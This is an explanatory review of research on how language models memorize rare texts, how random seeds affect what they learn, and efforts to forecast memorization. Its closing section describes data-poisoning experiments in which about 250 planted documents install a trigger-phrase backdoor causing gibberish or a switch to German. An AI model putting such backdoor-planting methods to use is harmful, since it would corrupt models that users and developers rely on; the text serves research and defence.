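A model's ability to absorb a text may also change during training. Biderman and colleagues cite a 2024 finding by Duan and colleagues that models absorb text best about 10–20% of the way through training. They suggest that a very early model may not yet have learned enough about language to store passages word for word, while a later one has less spare capacity. The other material the model is learning at the time could also matter.

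The evidence for this peak is less consistent than the evidence for recency. Biderman and colleagues also cite a finding from the same work by Duan and colleagues that later checkpoints memorize more readily. When Chang and colleagues inserted their facts after 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens, the immediate gain from each exposure was about the same. Forgetting was slower at the last checkpoint, but the difference disappeared when they used the same learning rate at all three. However, the seven-billion-parameter model gained more per exposure than the one-billion-parameter model.

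### How common examples can help rare ones

Early in training, a model may also lack the internal connections it needs to learn individual facts. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues studied this in *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) by training a small language model on made-up biographies that each gave six facts about a person. They reworded each biography every time it appeared and tested the model on wordings it had not seen for that person.

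The model quickly learned which answers were plausible, such as which cities people might come from. Its accuracy on individual people then stayed near zero for thousands of steps in some runs before rising. The length of this plateau grew as the 0.81 power of the number of people, so doubling the population made it about 75% longer.

During the plateau, the model was learning attention patterns, which determine which earlier tokens influence a prediction. To predict someone's birthplace, for example, the model has to use the person's name. Zucchet and colleagues tested whether this learning caused the delay by training a new model with attention patterns copied from one that had already passed the plateau, and the plateau disappeared. Copying patterns from very early in training made learning slower than using untrained ones, probably because the early model attended to the type of fact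 and gave little weight to the name.

The same attention patterns work for everyone, so a model can develop them on common people and then use them to learn about rare ones. To test this, the team made the frequency of the *i*th most common person proportional to 1/*i*^α. When α is 0, everyone is equally common, and when it is 1, the frequencies follow a Zipf distribution. Values of α between 0.6 and 0.8 gave the shortest plateau for every population size. More uneven data lengthened the plateau again, probably because the model overfitted, learning the few most common people in a way that did not carry over to others.

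Even when uneven data shortens the plateau, the model learns rare people more slowly once the plateau is over. With 64,000 people and an α of 0.7, the most common person appears about 700 times as often as the average, and the rarest only 31% as often. The best distribution was more uneven when training was short or the population was large, because the plateau would otherwise have taken up more of the run.

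A schedule that changed during training worked better than any fixed distribution. The team trained first on a subset of people, then on everyone equally. With 128,000 people and 16,000 steps, the model got 94.9% of the facts right. A model trained on only 83,000 people throughout got 97.7% of the facts about those people right, or about 63% of the facts about all 128,000. The experiments changed the data but not the model, so they show that the distribution itself affects which rare facts a model learns, at least in this simple setting.

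Later training can still undo that learning. When the team continued training a finished model only on new people, its accuracy on the original ones collapsed within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Mixing in some of the original biographies reduced the damage. Accuracy did not collapse when the team trained the model further on people it had already seen but only partly learned. Its accuracy on a group of rare people rose from about 50% to nearly 70%, and its accuracy on the common ones stayed nearly perfect.

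## How much depends on the random starting point?

A model may learn only one of two texts that match in frequency, content and timing, partly by chance. The random seed sets the initialization and usually the order of the data, so repeating a run with a new seed can change both. Whether the new run learns the same rare patterns depends largely on how close those patterns are to the limit of what the model can learn.

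### A network simple enough to solve

*Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) works out how a linear network with one hidden layer learns over time when its inputs are uncorrelated. The training data then breaks down into separate patterns, each linking one direction in the input to one direction in the output. A pattern's strength *s* measures how closely those directions are correlated, and it tends to be lower when fewer examples share the pattern.

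Let *u* be how much of a pattern the network has learned. It starts at a small random value *a* and rises towards *s*. If the patterns begin in separate parts of the hidden layer, each one grows according to

du/dt = 2u(s − u)

Growth is slow while *u* is small, then speeds up, then levels off as *u* approaches *s*. This S-shaped curve is called logistic growth. The pattern reaches half its final size at time

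t = ln((s − a)/a) / (2s)

where one unit of time is one divided by the learning rate, measured in passes through the data.

| Strength *s* | Starting size *a* | Time to reach half size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 2.3 |
| 1 | 0.001 | 3.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 11 |
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 23 |

The time needed to learn a pattern depends only logarithmically on the starting size. Making the starting size ten times smaller delays learning a pattern of strength 1 by just over one time unit, while a pattern ten times weaker takes five to seven times as long to learn.

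The seed can still change the order in which the network learns patterns of similar strength. Suppose one pattern has strength 1 and starts at 0.001. A weaker pattern that starts twice as large will reach half its final size sooner than the first if its strength is above about 0.88. If it starts ten times as large, a strength of about 0.59 is enough. But a network that has room for every pattern and trains for long enough will learn them all, whatever the seed.

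### When there is not enough room

In a linear network, patterns that get an early start can exclude stronger ones only temporarily, even when the hidden layer is too small to hold them all. Saxe and colleagues explain that a network with room for *N* patterns can settle permanently only on the *N* strongest.

But replacing a weaker pattern can take a long time. Suppose the layer has room for one pattern and there are two candidates, with strengths 1 and 0.95. The stronger starts at 0.001 and the weaker at 0.01. According to the same equations, the ratio of the stronger to the weaker grows as e^(0.1*t*). The layer is almost full by time 5, when the weaker pattern takes up 86% of it. The two aren't equal until time 23, so a model trained only until time 10 would have mostly learned the weaker pattern.

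If the two strengths are equal, the ratio never changes, so the starting values decide the outcome. The same effect may have determined which of Gu and colleagues' equally common biographies a model learned.

Researchers had already proposed that random starting values favor some parts of a network over others. In *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2018), Frankle and Carbin removed connections from trained networks and found smaller networks inside them that could train about as well as the originals. They called these "winning tickets" because their structure and starting values happened to suit learning. *Pixelated Butterfly* (2021) summarizes a later finding that such a subnetwork reaches full accuracy only if its training is stable against the randomness of the gradient steps. These results concern overall accuracy, so they do not show whether models with different starting values learn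 different rare patterns.

More direct evidence comes from networks that learn modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. A network can do this by arranging the numbers in a circle, and many orders are equally useful. Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024) found in *Survival of the Fittest Representation* that networks with 29 possible circles typically kept only three to five. They fixed the starting values that represent the numbers, then trained many networks with everything else random. The correlation between a circle's starting size and how often it lasted was 0.85. When they made one circle much larger at the start, it almost always lasted, so starting size affects which circles last.

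Predicting whether an individual circle would survive was harder. A classifier that used each circle's starting size and early growth was right 83.8% of the time. But since most circles disappear, predicting that every circle would disappear should be right 83% to 90% of the time, unless the team used equal numbers of surviving and disappearing circles.

In this task, the random starting point matters less when the network is larger. Ding and colleagues found that networks with more dimensions kept more circles. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, studied a network with 512 neurons and 11 possible frequencies, each corresponding to one circle. Every neuron ended up with a single frequency, and they proved for a simplified version of the network that the starting values determine which one. Together, the 512 neurons covered all 11 frequencies.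 If each neuron were assigned a frequency at random, a network of 10 neurons would miss any given frequency about 39% of the time, while a network of 512 would almost never miss one.

### Runs that have a skill and runs that lack it

The frequencies in modular addition are alternative ways to do one task. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) tested whether the seed can determine if a network learns a skill at all. They trained networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits, using 200 seeds at each network size, and tested them on 40-digit numbers.

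None of the smallest networks learned the skill. At a certain size, some runs began to succeed, and the results split into two groups with few runs in between. The share of successful runs then rose gradually with size, so there were two thresholds, a minimum size at which the skill became possible and a larger size at which most runs learned it. A researcher who trained only one network at each size might see a sudden jump in ability or steady progress, depending on the seeds.

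The share of relevant training data had a similar effect. Zhao and colleagues took Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with half a billion parameters, and replaced the weights in its last attention layer and output layer with random values. They made 80 such versions for each mixture of news articles and multiple-choice questions, then continued training each version on its mixture.

| Share of multiple-choice questions | Scores across the 80 runs |
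|---|---|
| 5% | Most near 0% |
| 10% | One group near 0%, another at 25% or more |
| Above 20% | All around 25% or more |

Random guessing scores 25%, so the main difference was whether a model had learned to answer in the required format. A model three times as large learned the format in every run at a share of 10%. These runs might vary less than fully independent ones would, because most of each model's parameters started with the same values.

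Making a model larger does not always make the outcome more certain. In another experiment, small language models learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fit two different rules. The correct rule was to move the main auxiliary verb to the front, and the wrong one was to move whichever auxiliary came first. Other training sentences gave indirect evidence for one rule or the other. When 90% of them favored the correct rule, most three-layer models scored around 70% on cases that distinguished the rules. Six-layer models applied a single rule more consistently, so most scored 100%, but some applied the wrong rule and scored 0%.

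The split also appeared in the loss on these tasks, so it was not just a result of counting answers as right or wrong. But the overall training losses of 80 language-model runs formed a single smooth peak, with no sign of separate groups.

### Comparing language models with different seeds

van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, repeated the training of small Pythia models with new seeds, for a total of ten runs at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Average accuracy on standard tests was nearly the same across seeds, apart from two runs of the largest model that had sudden spikes in loss.

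The models agreed much less on individual questions. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and found values of about 0.5. On a test with four equally common answers, a kappa of 0.5 would mean two models gave the same answer about 62% of the time. The models were small and many of the questions were hard for them, so some of the disagreement may come from guessing. Initialization and data order both changed with the seed, so the results do not separate their effects.

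In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) used five of these runs at each size to compare the models' next-token probabilities. Models trained from different seeds made similar predictions when the next token was common, but when it was rare, they differed more at the end of training than at the beginning. Models can easily end up further apart than they began, because untrained models all give nearly equal probability to every token. Still, the contrast with common tokens suggests that chance matters more for rare material. Larger models also became more alike late in training, while the smallest ended about as far apart as they had started.

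An uncommon word can be easy to predict from its context, so a rare token is not the same as a rare pattern. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) come closer to measuring seed effects on memorized text. They trained a 1.6-billion-parameter model and found 151,598 sequences whose second half it could complete word for word from the first. They then deleted exact copies of those sequences from the data and trained five new models from scratch.

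Each new model could still complete about 60,000 to 66,000 of the sequences, often because the data contained near-copies or the text followed a predictable pattern. The models completed different but overlapping sets. Of the 60,742 sequences the first model completed, the second also completed 82%, and all five completed only 56%.

Chance explains only part of this. If every sequence had the same chance of being completed in each run, independently of the other runs, all five models would have completed only about 1,800 of the same sequences. They shared 34,185. Some sequences must therefore have been very likely to be completed in every run, while others depended on the seed. The models completed this text after it was removed from the training data, so the proportions could be different for rare text that remains there.

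### The same memories, different behaviour

Even when every run memorizes the same examples, the seed can affect how the models behave on other inputs. Attri and Guth trained 20 networks on the same 50,000 photographs with the same random labels, changing only the initialization. By the end, the networks agreed almost perfectly on the training photographs, but on new ones they gave confident answers that often contradicted one another.

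Networks trained on the true labels agreed much more on new photographs, so this was not just a general effect of initialization. Random labels contain no rule to learn, and each network generalized from them differently. When Attri and Guth replaced the photographs with random pixels, the networks disagreed almost as much as if their answers had been independent.

Knowing which examples a model has memorized is therefore not enough to predict its behaviour on new inputs. Similarly, knowing that a language model has memorized a rare fact might not be enough to predict how it will answer a differently worded question about that fact. Attri and Guth leave the study of facts in language models to future work.

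### A probability for each pattern

If the outcome varies with the seed, a forecast made before training should give each pattern a probability. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained 60,000 copies of an image classifier with different seeds and found that whether a copy classified one test image correctly was almost independent of whether it classified another correctly. For example, one image was classified correctly in 36.2% of runs and another in 60.7%. If the two outcomes were independent, both would be correct in 21.97% of runs, and the actual figure was 21.83%. Across the whole test set, only five pairs of images departed from independence by more than two percentage points.

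This held only after long training. With 64 passes through the data, the standard deviation of overall accuracy across runs was 0.149 points, close to the 0.145 expected under independence. With four passes, it was 0.56 points instead of the expected 0.22, so some runs were better than others across many images. Large language models usually see most of their data only a few times, so their successes and failures on different rare patterns may also be linked.

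In modular addition, the starting parameters contain some information that a forecaster could use, but it is probably much harder to use in a large model. Jordan reviews earlier studies that reached different conclusions about whether initialization or data order matters more. One study found that changing a single bit of the starting parameters made models disagree as much as using a new seed did. Jordan reproduced this, although the result depended on the length of training. If large models are this sensitive, training the model may be the only way to find out what a particular seed will produce.

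A small proxy run with the same seed can't show whether the full run will learn a particular rare pattern. Zhao and colleagues point out that the starting values a seed produces at one model size have no meaningful relation to those it produces at another. Proxy runs can help estimate how likely the pattern is to be learned, but the estimate needs adjusting because that probability changes with model size.

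Estimating a probability accurately takes many runs. If a model learns a pattern half the time, ten runs give an estimate with a 95% margin of error of about 31 percentage points. A hundred runs reduce this to 10 points, and 400 to 5. Rare outcomes are also easy to miss. If a behaviour appears in none of ten runs, its true probability could still be as high as 26%. Ruling out a probability above 1% takes about 300 runs in which the behaviour never appears.

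Researchers can use the same runs to study many patterns at once. Five runs provide little information about any one text, but they can give a good estimate of the average for thousands of similar texts if the outcomes are close to independent.

Data-poisoning experiments show how little is known about variation near a threshold. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) trained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, with three seeds for each setting. The backdoor worked in all 24 models trained with 250 poisoned documents and in none of the 24 trained with 100. If we treat each group of 24 as repeats of one experiment, the true success rate is probably at least 88% with 250 documents and at most 12% with 100. The paper did not test any counts between 100 and 250, where the seed is most likely to matter.

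No study has measured how the seed affects which rare patterns a large language model learns. That would require training the model many times with different seeds and recording which rare facts, texts or triggers each copy learned. Van der Wal and colleagues mention that another team trained ten seven-billion-parameter models with different seeds, but the checkpoints are not public. Biderman and colleagues argue in a 2026 position paper that without systematic studies of this kind, researchers cannot tell whether a result holds for training in general or only for one run.

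## Can we forecast which examples a model will memorize?

Models memorize some texts in nearly every run, regardless of the random seed, so a run that uses less compute might help predict which texts a large model will memorize. In 2023, Biderman and colleagues tested this with smaller models and with early checkpoints of the large model itself. Researchers have since tried to predict memorization from the text and from the gradients it produces. These methods do better than guessing, but none has yet reliably predicted which individual texts in a large training set a model will memorize.

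### Smaller models and early checkpoints

The Pythia models suited this experiment because they all trained on the same public data in the same order. Biderman and colleagues applied their 32-token test of extractability only to the start of each 2,048-token training sequence, because running the whole dataset through a model takes about a third as much compute as training on it. If a small model could reproduce a sequence, they predicted that the 12-billion-parameter model would too.

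Precision is the share of flagged sequences that the large model memorized. Recall is the share of the large model's memorized sequences that the forecast flagged. Recall matters more to an engineer who wants to keep certain texts out of a model.

| Finished model used as the forecast | Training cost, relative to the 12B model | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.6% | 95.6% | 19.7% |
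| 410M | 3.4% | 94.0% | 40.1% |
| 1.4B | 12% | 92.6% | 55.4% |
| 2.8B | 23% | 90.9% | 65.8% |
| 6.9B | 58% | 88.4% | 79.5% |

If a small model had memorized a text, the large one almost certainly had too. But the 1.4B model failed to reproduce 45% of what the 12B model memorized, so a small model's failure to reproduce a text did not show that the large one would fail too. Developers often want to forecast from models even smaller than 1.4B.

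Early checkpoints predicted memorization no better. After 16% of its training, the 12B model could reproduce only half of the sequences it would eventually memorize. This share, the recall, reached 71% after 58% of training and 92% after 86%. With the compute needed to reach the 58% checkpoint, an engineer could instead train the 6.9B model to the end and get a recall of nearly 80%. The checkpoint and smaller-model comparisons may not cover exactly the same sequences, since the earliest checkpoint had seen only the first 23 million of 146 million.

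An earlier draft of the paper reported much higher recall for checkpoints because of an analysis error. Biderman and colleagues still say in their 2026 position paper that checkpoints predict memorization better than smaller, fully trained models do, but the corrected numbers do not support this for the same amount of compute.

Forecasts of a model's overall loss work partly because loss follows a smooth curve as computation increases, but recall followed no such simple law. With less than about 1% of the full compute budget, training a larger model briefly gave better forecasts. Between 1% and 10%, model size made no difference, and above 10%, the smallest model that could use the budget gave the best forecast. The results were similar when memorization was defined as 64 matching tokens instead of 32, and when the models were trained on deduplicated data.

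Biderman and colleagues concluded that neither method was reliable unless the engineer used a sizable fraction of the full run's compute. They suggested putting sensitive texts at the start of the training data, so that even a short trial run would include them. *LLM360* (2023) repeated the measurement on Amber, another language model with public data and checkpoints, and found a strong correlation between what its checkpoints had memorized. Even with a strong correlation, a forecast can miss many memorized texts, as it did in Pythia.

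### Recited, reconstructed and recollected text

The 2023 forecasts took no account of what the texts contained. Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, used the content and the number of copies to sort the texts that Pythia models could reproduce into three groups:

- Recited texts have at least six copies in the training data. Many are Bible verses, software licences or website boilerplate.
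- Reconstructed texts follow a simple template, such as "181 182 183 184". A model can complete these without having stored them.
- Recollected texts have five copies or fewer and do not follow one of these templates.

In the 12B model, about 84% of the extractable texts were recited, 3% reconstructed and 13% recollected. The recollected group grew fastest with model size. The 12B model had about 13 times as many recollected texts as the 70M model, but only four times as many recited ones. This fits the theory that larger models can keep rarer patterns, and may partly explain why small models miss so much of what a large model memorizes.

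The team chose six copies as the dividing line because the difference in perplexity between memorized texts and others was greatest there. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text and is calculated from the average loss. Among texts with few copies, memorized ones had clearly lower perplexity than others, but among heavily copied texts the difference almost vanished. A predictor that gives perplexity the same weight everywhere will therefore do badly on one group or the other.

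Prashanth and colleagues compared one statistical model for all texts with three separate models, one for each group. All used the same information, including each text's copy count, perplexity, token frequency and compressibility. The three models predicted more accurately overall, and their probabilities matched the actual rates more closely. They also beat three models whose groups came from an automatic search.

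The exception was recollected text, where the model had not memorized many of the flagged texts. This is a serious weakness, because a private detail that appears once or twice online would fall into this group.

The weights in these models suggest that a rare text is easier to recall when it contains no rare tokens and when it has a few extra copies, although copies beyond the fifth made little difference. An unusual opening also seems to help, probably because it points to only one continuation. However, the copy counts include only exact matches. Many recollected texts were legal or religious passages, which may exist elsewhere in slightly different versions, so the model may have been trained on them more often than the counts show.

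The perplexities also came from models that had already finished training, so this was not strictly a forecast. To make one, an engineer would have to estimate the perplexities from a smaller model or an early checkpoint.

### Forecasts during fine-tuning

Prediction may be easier in fine-tuning, where developers train an existing model further on a small dataset. In *Early Detection and Reduction of Memorisation for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning*, Slack and Al Moubayed (2025) fine-tuned eight models of 1.4 to 70 billion parameters on up to 5,000 examples each, with up to eight passes through the data. After each pass, they measured how many sequences of four to six tokens in a model's continuation matched the original text.

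Examples that a model would reproduce word for word after the next pass usually scored higher than examples it never memorized. Stopping training when the average score exceeded 20% reduced memorization with little loss of performance. These results compare typical scores for groups of examples, so they do not give a false-alarm rate for a single text.

In *Predicting memorization within Large Language Models fine-tuned for classification*, Dentan, Buscaldi and colleagues (2024) paused training once the median loss had fallen by 95% and flagged the examples whose labels still fit poorly with the model's internal activations. On average, this caught 65.8% of the examples that the finished model memorized and wrongly flagged 23.3% of the rest. Flagging the examples with the highest loss worked about as well if the threshold was well chosen.

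In this study, high loss predicted that the model would memorize an example, whereas in Pythia low loss did, because the two studies defined memorization differently. Dentan and colleagues counted an example as memorized if the model's output gave strong evidence that it had been in the training data. Like Feldman's memorization score, this definition favors examples that are hard to predict. A forecaster therefore has to decide which definition of memorization to use before choosing a signal to predict it.

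A third study gives a much better forecast, but its method requires a lot of computation. It uses distillation, in which a small student model learns to imitate the predictions of a larger teacher. In *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 12B Pythia teacher on a million web texts, then trained a 1.4B student to imitate it on the same texts. For comparison, they fine-tuned an ordinary 1.4B model. They trained each 1.4B model three times, with different seeds.

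Of the 706 texts the students memorized, 676 were among the 1,372 that both the teacher and the ordinary models had memorized. Flagging those 1,372 would have caught 96% of the students' memorized texts, and about half of the flags would have been right. That accuracy is impressive given that the students memorized only about 7 texts in 10,000, but it relies on training an ordinary model as large as the student.

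The ordinary model also has to come from the same family. When Borkar and colleagues trained Pythia, OLMo-2 and Qwen-3 models on the same data, the sets of texts that the three families memorized did not overlap, even though every family tended to memorize texts that compress well. The test may explain part of this, because the families split text into tokens differently, so a 50-token opening ends at a different point in each.

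### Splitting up the change in loss

Every gradient step slightly changes the model's loss on every text, including texts that are not in the batch. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, used these changes to study why Pythia models keep some texts and lose others. They write the effect of a parameter update on one text as

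change in loss = −(sensitivity × update size × alignment)

Sensitivity is the length of the text's gradient, which measures how strongly the text's loss changes when the parameters move. Update size is how far the parameters move. Alignment is the cosine similarity between the update and the direction that lowers the text's loss fastest, so it is positive if the update helps the model predict the text and negative if it hurts. The formula is exact if the gradient is averaged along the path between the old and new parameters.

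A full update is the sum of contributions from each text in the batch, from weight decay (which shrinks all the parameters slightly at each step), and from momentum (which carries over some of the previous updates). The formula applies to each contribution separately, and the effects add up to the total change in loss.

Suppose a text has a sensitivity of 2. When it appears in a batch, it contributes an update of size 0.01 with an alignment of 0.35, so its loss falls by 0.007. If the other data then produces updates of the same size with an alignment of −0.01, each one raises the text's loss by 0.0002, and after 35 steps the loss is back where it started. If the alignment of those later updates were zero, the loss would stay at its lower value indefinitely.

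Eichin and colleagues chose 128 natural-language texts for each of six Pythia models, which ranged from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Each set had 32 recited texts, 32 recollected texts, and 64 controls that the finished model could not reproduce. Half of the controls had more than five copies in the training data, and half had five or fewer. At each checkpoint, they simulated a gradient step on a batch of training data with the chosen texts added. They left out momentum, and they had to estimate part of the optimizer's state because the public checkpoints do not include it.

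In the one-billion-parameter model, the loss on recited texts fell below that of the controls by step 256. The loss on recollected texts did so by step 1,000, less than 1% of the way through training. By step 10,000, the model correctly predicted more than 80% of the tokens in memorized texts, almost twice the share for the controls. Most memorized texts were not yet extractable, since that requires 32 correct tokens in a row.

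### Why repeated texts need repeating

The groups differed in how closely a text's update aligned with the direction that lowers its loss. This alignment would be 1 if the update followed the text's gradient, but it is lower because the optimizer rescales the update for each parameter. For most of training, it was 0.3 to 0.4 for recited texts, about 0.25 for recollected texts and about 0.18 for controls. An update of a given size therefore helped the model learn a memorized text more than a control text.

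The other training data's alignment with recited texts became negative at step 256 and kept falling, so ordinary training constantly damaged what the model had stored. Weight decay also damaged it. Much of the damage was in the lowest layers, where the texts were also most sensitive to change. For recollected texts, the average alignment with other data was close to zero.

Eichin and colleagues conclude that recited texts need many copies because the model has to keep relearning them, while recollected texts are stored in directions that other updates hardly affect. Recited texts were damaged less in larger models, which may help explain why these models forget less.

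The measurements fit this account but don't show which is cause and which is effect. Once the loss on a text has levelled off, the improvement from training on that text must roughly cancel the damage from training on everything else. A text that appears often would then show more damage from other data, even if the model could have memorized it from fewer copies. Alignment with other data also doesn't explain why the model memorized some rare texts and not others, because it was near zero for the rare controls as well. Differences in how well each text's own update worked are a better candidate explanation.

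There is stronger evidence that the method finds where the texts are stored. Using influence scores computed only from data up to step 2,000, the team selected the parameters that had contributed most to memorizing the 64 texts, about 0.02% of the model's total. Setting these parameters to zero made almost all of the texts impossible to extract from the finished model. Smaller selections made at later steps also worked, and raised the loss on the control texts by less than 0.1.

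### Predicting from a single checkpoint

Eichin and colleagues then tested whether these quantities could predict which of the 128 texts the finished model would reproduce. They trained a linear classifier on five-sixths of the texts, tested it on the rest, and repeated this until every text had been in the test set. Half of the texts were memorized, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Model and checkpoint | Loss alone | Loss plus sensitivity, update size and alignments |
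|---|---|---|
| 1B, step 10,000 | 84.4% | 90.6% |
| 6.9B, step 10,000 | 77.3% | 88.3% |

Step 10,000 is about 7% of the way through training. The combined classifier for the 1B model peaked at 96.1% at step 40,000, a little over a quarter of the way through. Without the loss, the new measurements were right only 75.0% of the time at step 10,000, so they are most useful when combined with the loss.

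Loss was a weaker signal in the 6.9B model because larger models also predict the control texts well. The other measurements made up for much of this. The differences are uncertain because there were so few texts. The gain for the 1B model at step 10,000 was eight more correct answers out of 128, and the gain for the 6.9B model was fourteen.

### When memorized texts are rare

Models memorize far fewer than half of the texts in real training data. Suppose a model memorizes 1% of them, and a predictor is right 96.1% of the time on both memorized and unmemorized texts. Among 100,000 texts, 1,000 are memorized, and the predictor flags 961 of them. It also wrongly flags 3.9% of the other 99,000, which is 3,861 texts. Only about one in five of the 4,822 flagged texts is memorized.

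Overall accuracy doesn't show this problem. A useless rule that never flags anything would score 99% on the same texts, which is higher than 96.1%.

The share of memorized texts also varies widely. Biderman and colleagues found that the 12B Pythia model had memorized 1.62% of its training sequences. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (Chen, Han and Miyao, 2026) compared six model families and found rates that differed by up to a factor of 100. The highest rate, nearly 10%, was in the code model StarCoder. The same predictor would give very different results on these models.

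| Share of texts memorized | Share of flagged texts that are truly memorized |
|---|---|
| 10%, about the rate in StarCoder | 73% |
| 1.62%, as in the 12B Pythia model | 29% |
| 1% | 20% |
| 0.07%, as in the distilled students | 1.7% |

The 96.1% accuracy is optimistic because it is the best result from many checkpoints. It is also based on only 128 answers, 123 of them correct, so the true accuracy could plausibly be as low as 91%. If it were 91% and 1% of texts were memorized, only about one in eleven flagged texts would actually be memorized.

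The fine-tuning forecast by Dentan and colleagues has the same problem. In one of their experiments, the model memorized 2.8% of the examples. At the forecast's average detection and false-alarm rates, about one in thirteen flagged examples would be memorized.

Whether four false alarms for every real case are too many depends on what the engineer does with the flags. If deleting a text does little harm, removing the 4,822 flagged texts would cut the dataset by less than 5% and remove 96% of the texts the model would have memorized, though the model might then memorize others instead. If each flag requires a lawyer's review or a costly change to the training run, that many false alarms may be too many.

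A small model, by contrast, raises few false alarms but misses many memorized texts. At Pythia's memorization rate of 1.62%, 1,620 of every 100,000 texts would be memorized. The 1.4B model would flag about 970 texts, about 900 of them correctly, and miss about 720. The predictor with 96.1% recall would miss only about 60 but raise more than 3,800 false alarms.

### Why the problem is still open

In 2023, Biderman and colleagues asked whether anyone can predict which sequences a large model will memorize from a dataset in a fixed order, without training that model. In June 2026, they listed this as an open problem, judging their own methods insufficient and saying that later work had addressed related questions but not this one.

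Forecasting memorization is difficult partly because several causes act together, including how many copies of an example the training data contains, when they appear in training and how much spare capacity the model has. No theory yet combines these causes into a single prediction. Biderman and colleagues argue that such a theory would help developers decide when in training to introduce sensitive data, and whether a small model could safely train on data that a larger one would memorize.

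Better predictions of how much a model memorizes in total don't necessarily help predict which texts it memorizes. In image-generating models, *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) found that loss curvature is a good indicator of how much a model has memorized overall, but a poor indicator of which examples it has memorized.

The method that Eichin and colleagues published in September does not solve the problem either. It requires starting the full training run, and calculating the measurements for a whole dataset would be infeasible. They call their predictions a proof of concept. An engineer with a short list of sensitive texts might still be able to use it, since the calculation would cover only those texts.

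A forecast would be worth those resources only if it beat a simple rule based on the number of copies and the loss. Developers can count copies before training starts and can measure loss with little compute on a small model or an early checkpoint. Both are strong signals. Texts with at least six copies made up about 84% of what the 12B model memorized, and predictions from loss alone were correct about 84% of the time in the test on the 1B model. That test balanced the number of copies between memorized and unmemorized texts, so it does not show how much the new measurements would add to a rule that uses both copies and loss.

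A fair comparison would use a random sample of the training data, so that memorized texts are as rare as in practice. Each method would flag the same number of texts, and the score would be how many of them were memorized. Results for rare texts would be reported separately, because a rule that flagged every text with six or more copies would catch most memorized texts but none of the recollected ones. Recollected texts made up about 0.2% of the 12B model's training sequences. At that rate, even the 96.1% predictor would be wrong about roughly 19 of every 20 texts it flagged.

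Forecasts of exact reproduction are unlikely to be perfect, partly because of the random seed and partly because the test doesn't always give the same result. When Eichin and colleagues rechecked texts that the 2023 study had listed as extractable, 10–20% failed on the same models. Usually only a few tokens differed, probably because of small numerical differences in hardware and software. The share of tokens a model gets right would be a more stable target to predict than whether it gets all 32 right.

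## Why can a few hundred poisoned documents be enough?

It is hard to predict which ordinary texts a model will memorize, but experiments with planted triggers have found a simpler pattern. In data poisoning, an attacker adds examples to the training data to change how the model behaves, often by creating a backdoor. The poison count is the number of these examples, and the poison share is the fraction of the training data they make up. Earlier studies usually assumed that the attacker controls a fixed poison share, and so would have to write more documents as datasets grow. In 2025, Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor every model they trained, although some of the models saw over forty times as much clean data as others.

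### Runs with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents

The team trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, using about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for making good use of a fixed amount of computation. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice that much data, which made eight combinations of model size and dataset size. For each combination, they tried 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, placed at random in the data, with three seeds each, for a total of 72 models.

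The backdoor made a model write gibberish whenever its prompt contained a trigger phrase. The team chose this behaviour because they could measure it during pretraining, the first stage of training, on general text. Many backdoors that are more harmful can be measured only after fine-tuning. To test a model, the team gave it 300 ordinary openings with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of its continuations. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

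The trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size with 250 or 500 poisoned documents, but the backdoor never worked with 100. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, so 250 of them contain about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's training data.

| Model | Training tokens | Poison count | Poison share | Did the backdoor work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600M | 6 billion | 100 | 0.0028% | No |
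| 600M | 12 billion | 250 | 0.0035% | Yes |
| 600M | 24 billion | 250 | 0.0018% | Yes |
| 13B | 260 billion | 100 | 0.00006% | No |
| 13B | 260 billion | 250 | 0.00016% | Yes |

The first and third rows are the most informative because they use the same model size. The backdoor failed at a share of 0.0028% but worked at only 0.0018%, so the share alone cannot have determined the outcome.

The training curves in Anthropic's summary of the study suggest that 100 poisoned documents may have failed because training ended shortly before the backdoor would have appeared. With 500 documents, perplexity began to rise in all four model sizes after 20–25% of training, when the models had seen 100 to 125 poisoned documents. With 250, the rise began after 45–75% of training, when they had seen about 110 to 190.

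The threshold differed slightly between models. With 250 documents, the smallest model, which had 600 million parameters, was the last to respond, and its perplexity rose by only about 240, compared with 400 or more for the others. A rule based on poison share would predict the opposite, since the smallest model had the highest share.

### The same pattern with other behaviours

For a second test, Souly and colleagues resumed training the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model from its halfway point. This time the trigger made the model switch from English to German. Over 300 gradient steps, they varied the poison share from 0.1% to 5%. The attack success rate depended on how many poisoned sequences the model had trained on, and hardly at all on how much clean text was between them.

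The amount of earlier clean training made little difference either. The team started from checkpoints 24%, 50% and 99% of the way through training and used the same learning rate for all three. In each case, four batches containing only poisoned sequences produced a high success rate. Four batches contain about 4,100 sequences, far more than 250. The number needed depends on the behaviour and on how the examples are arranged.

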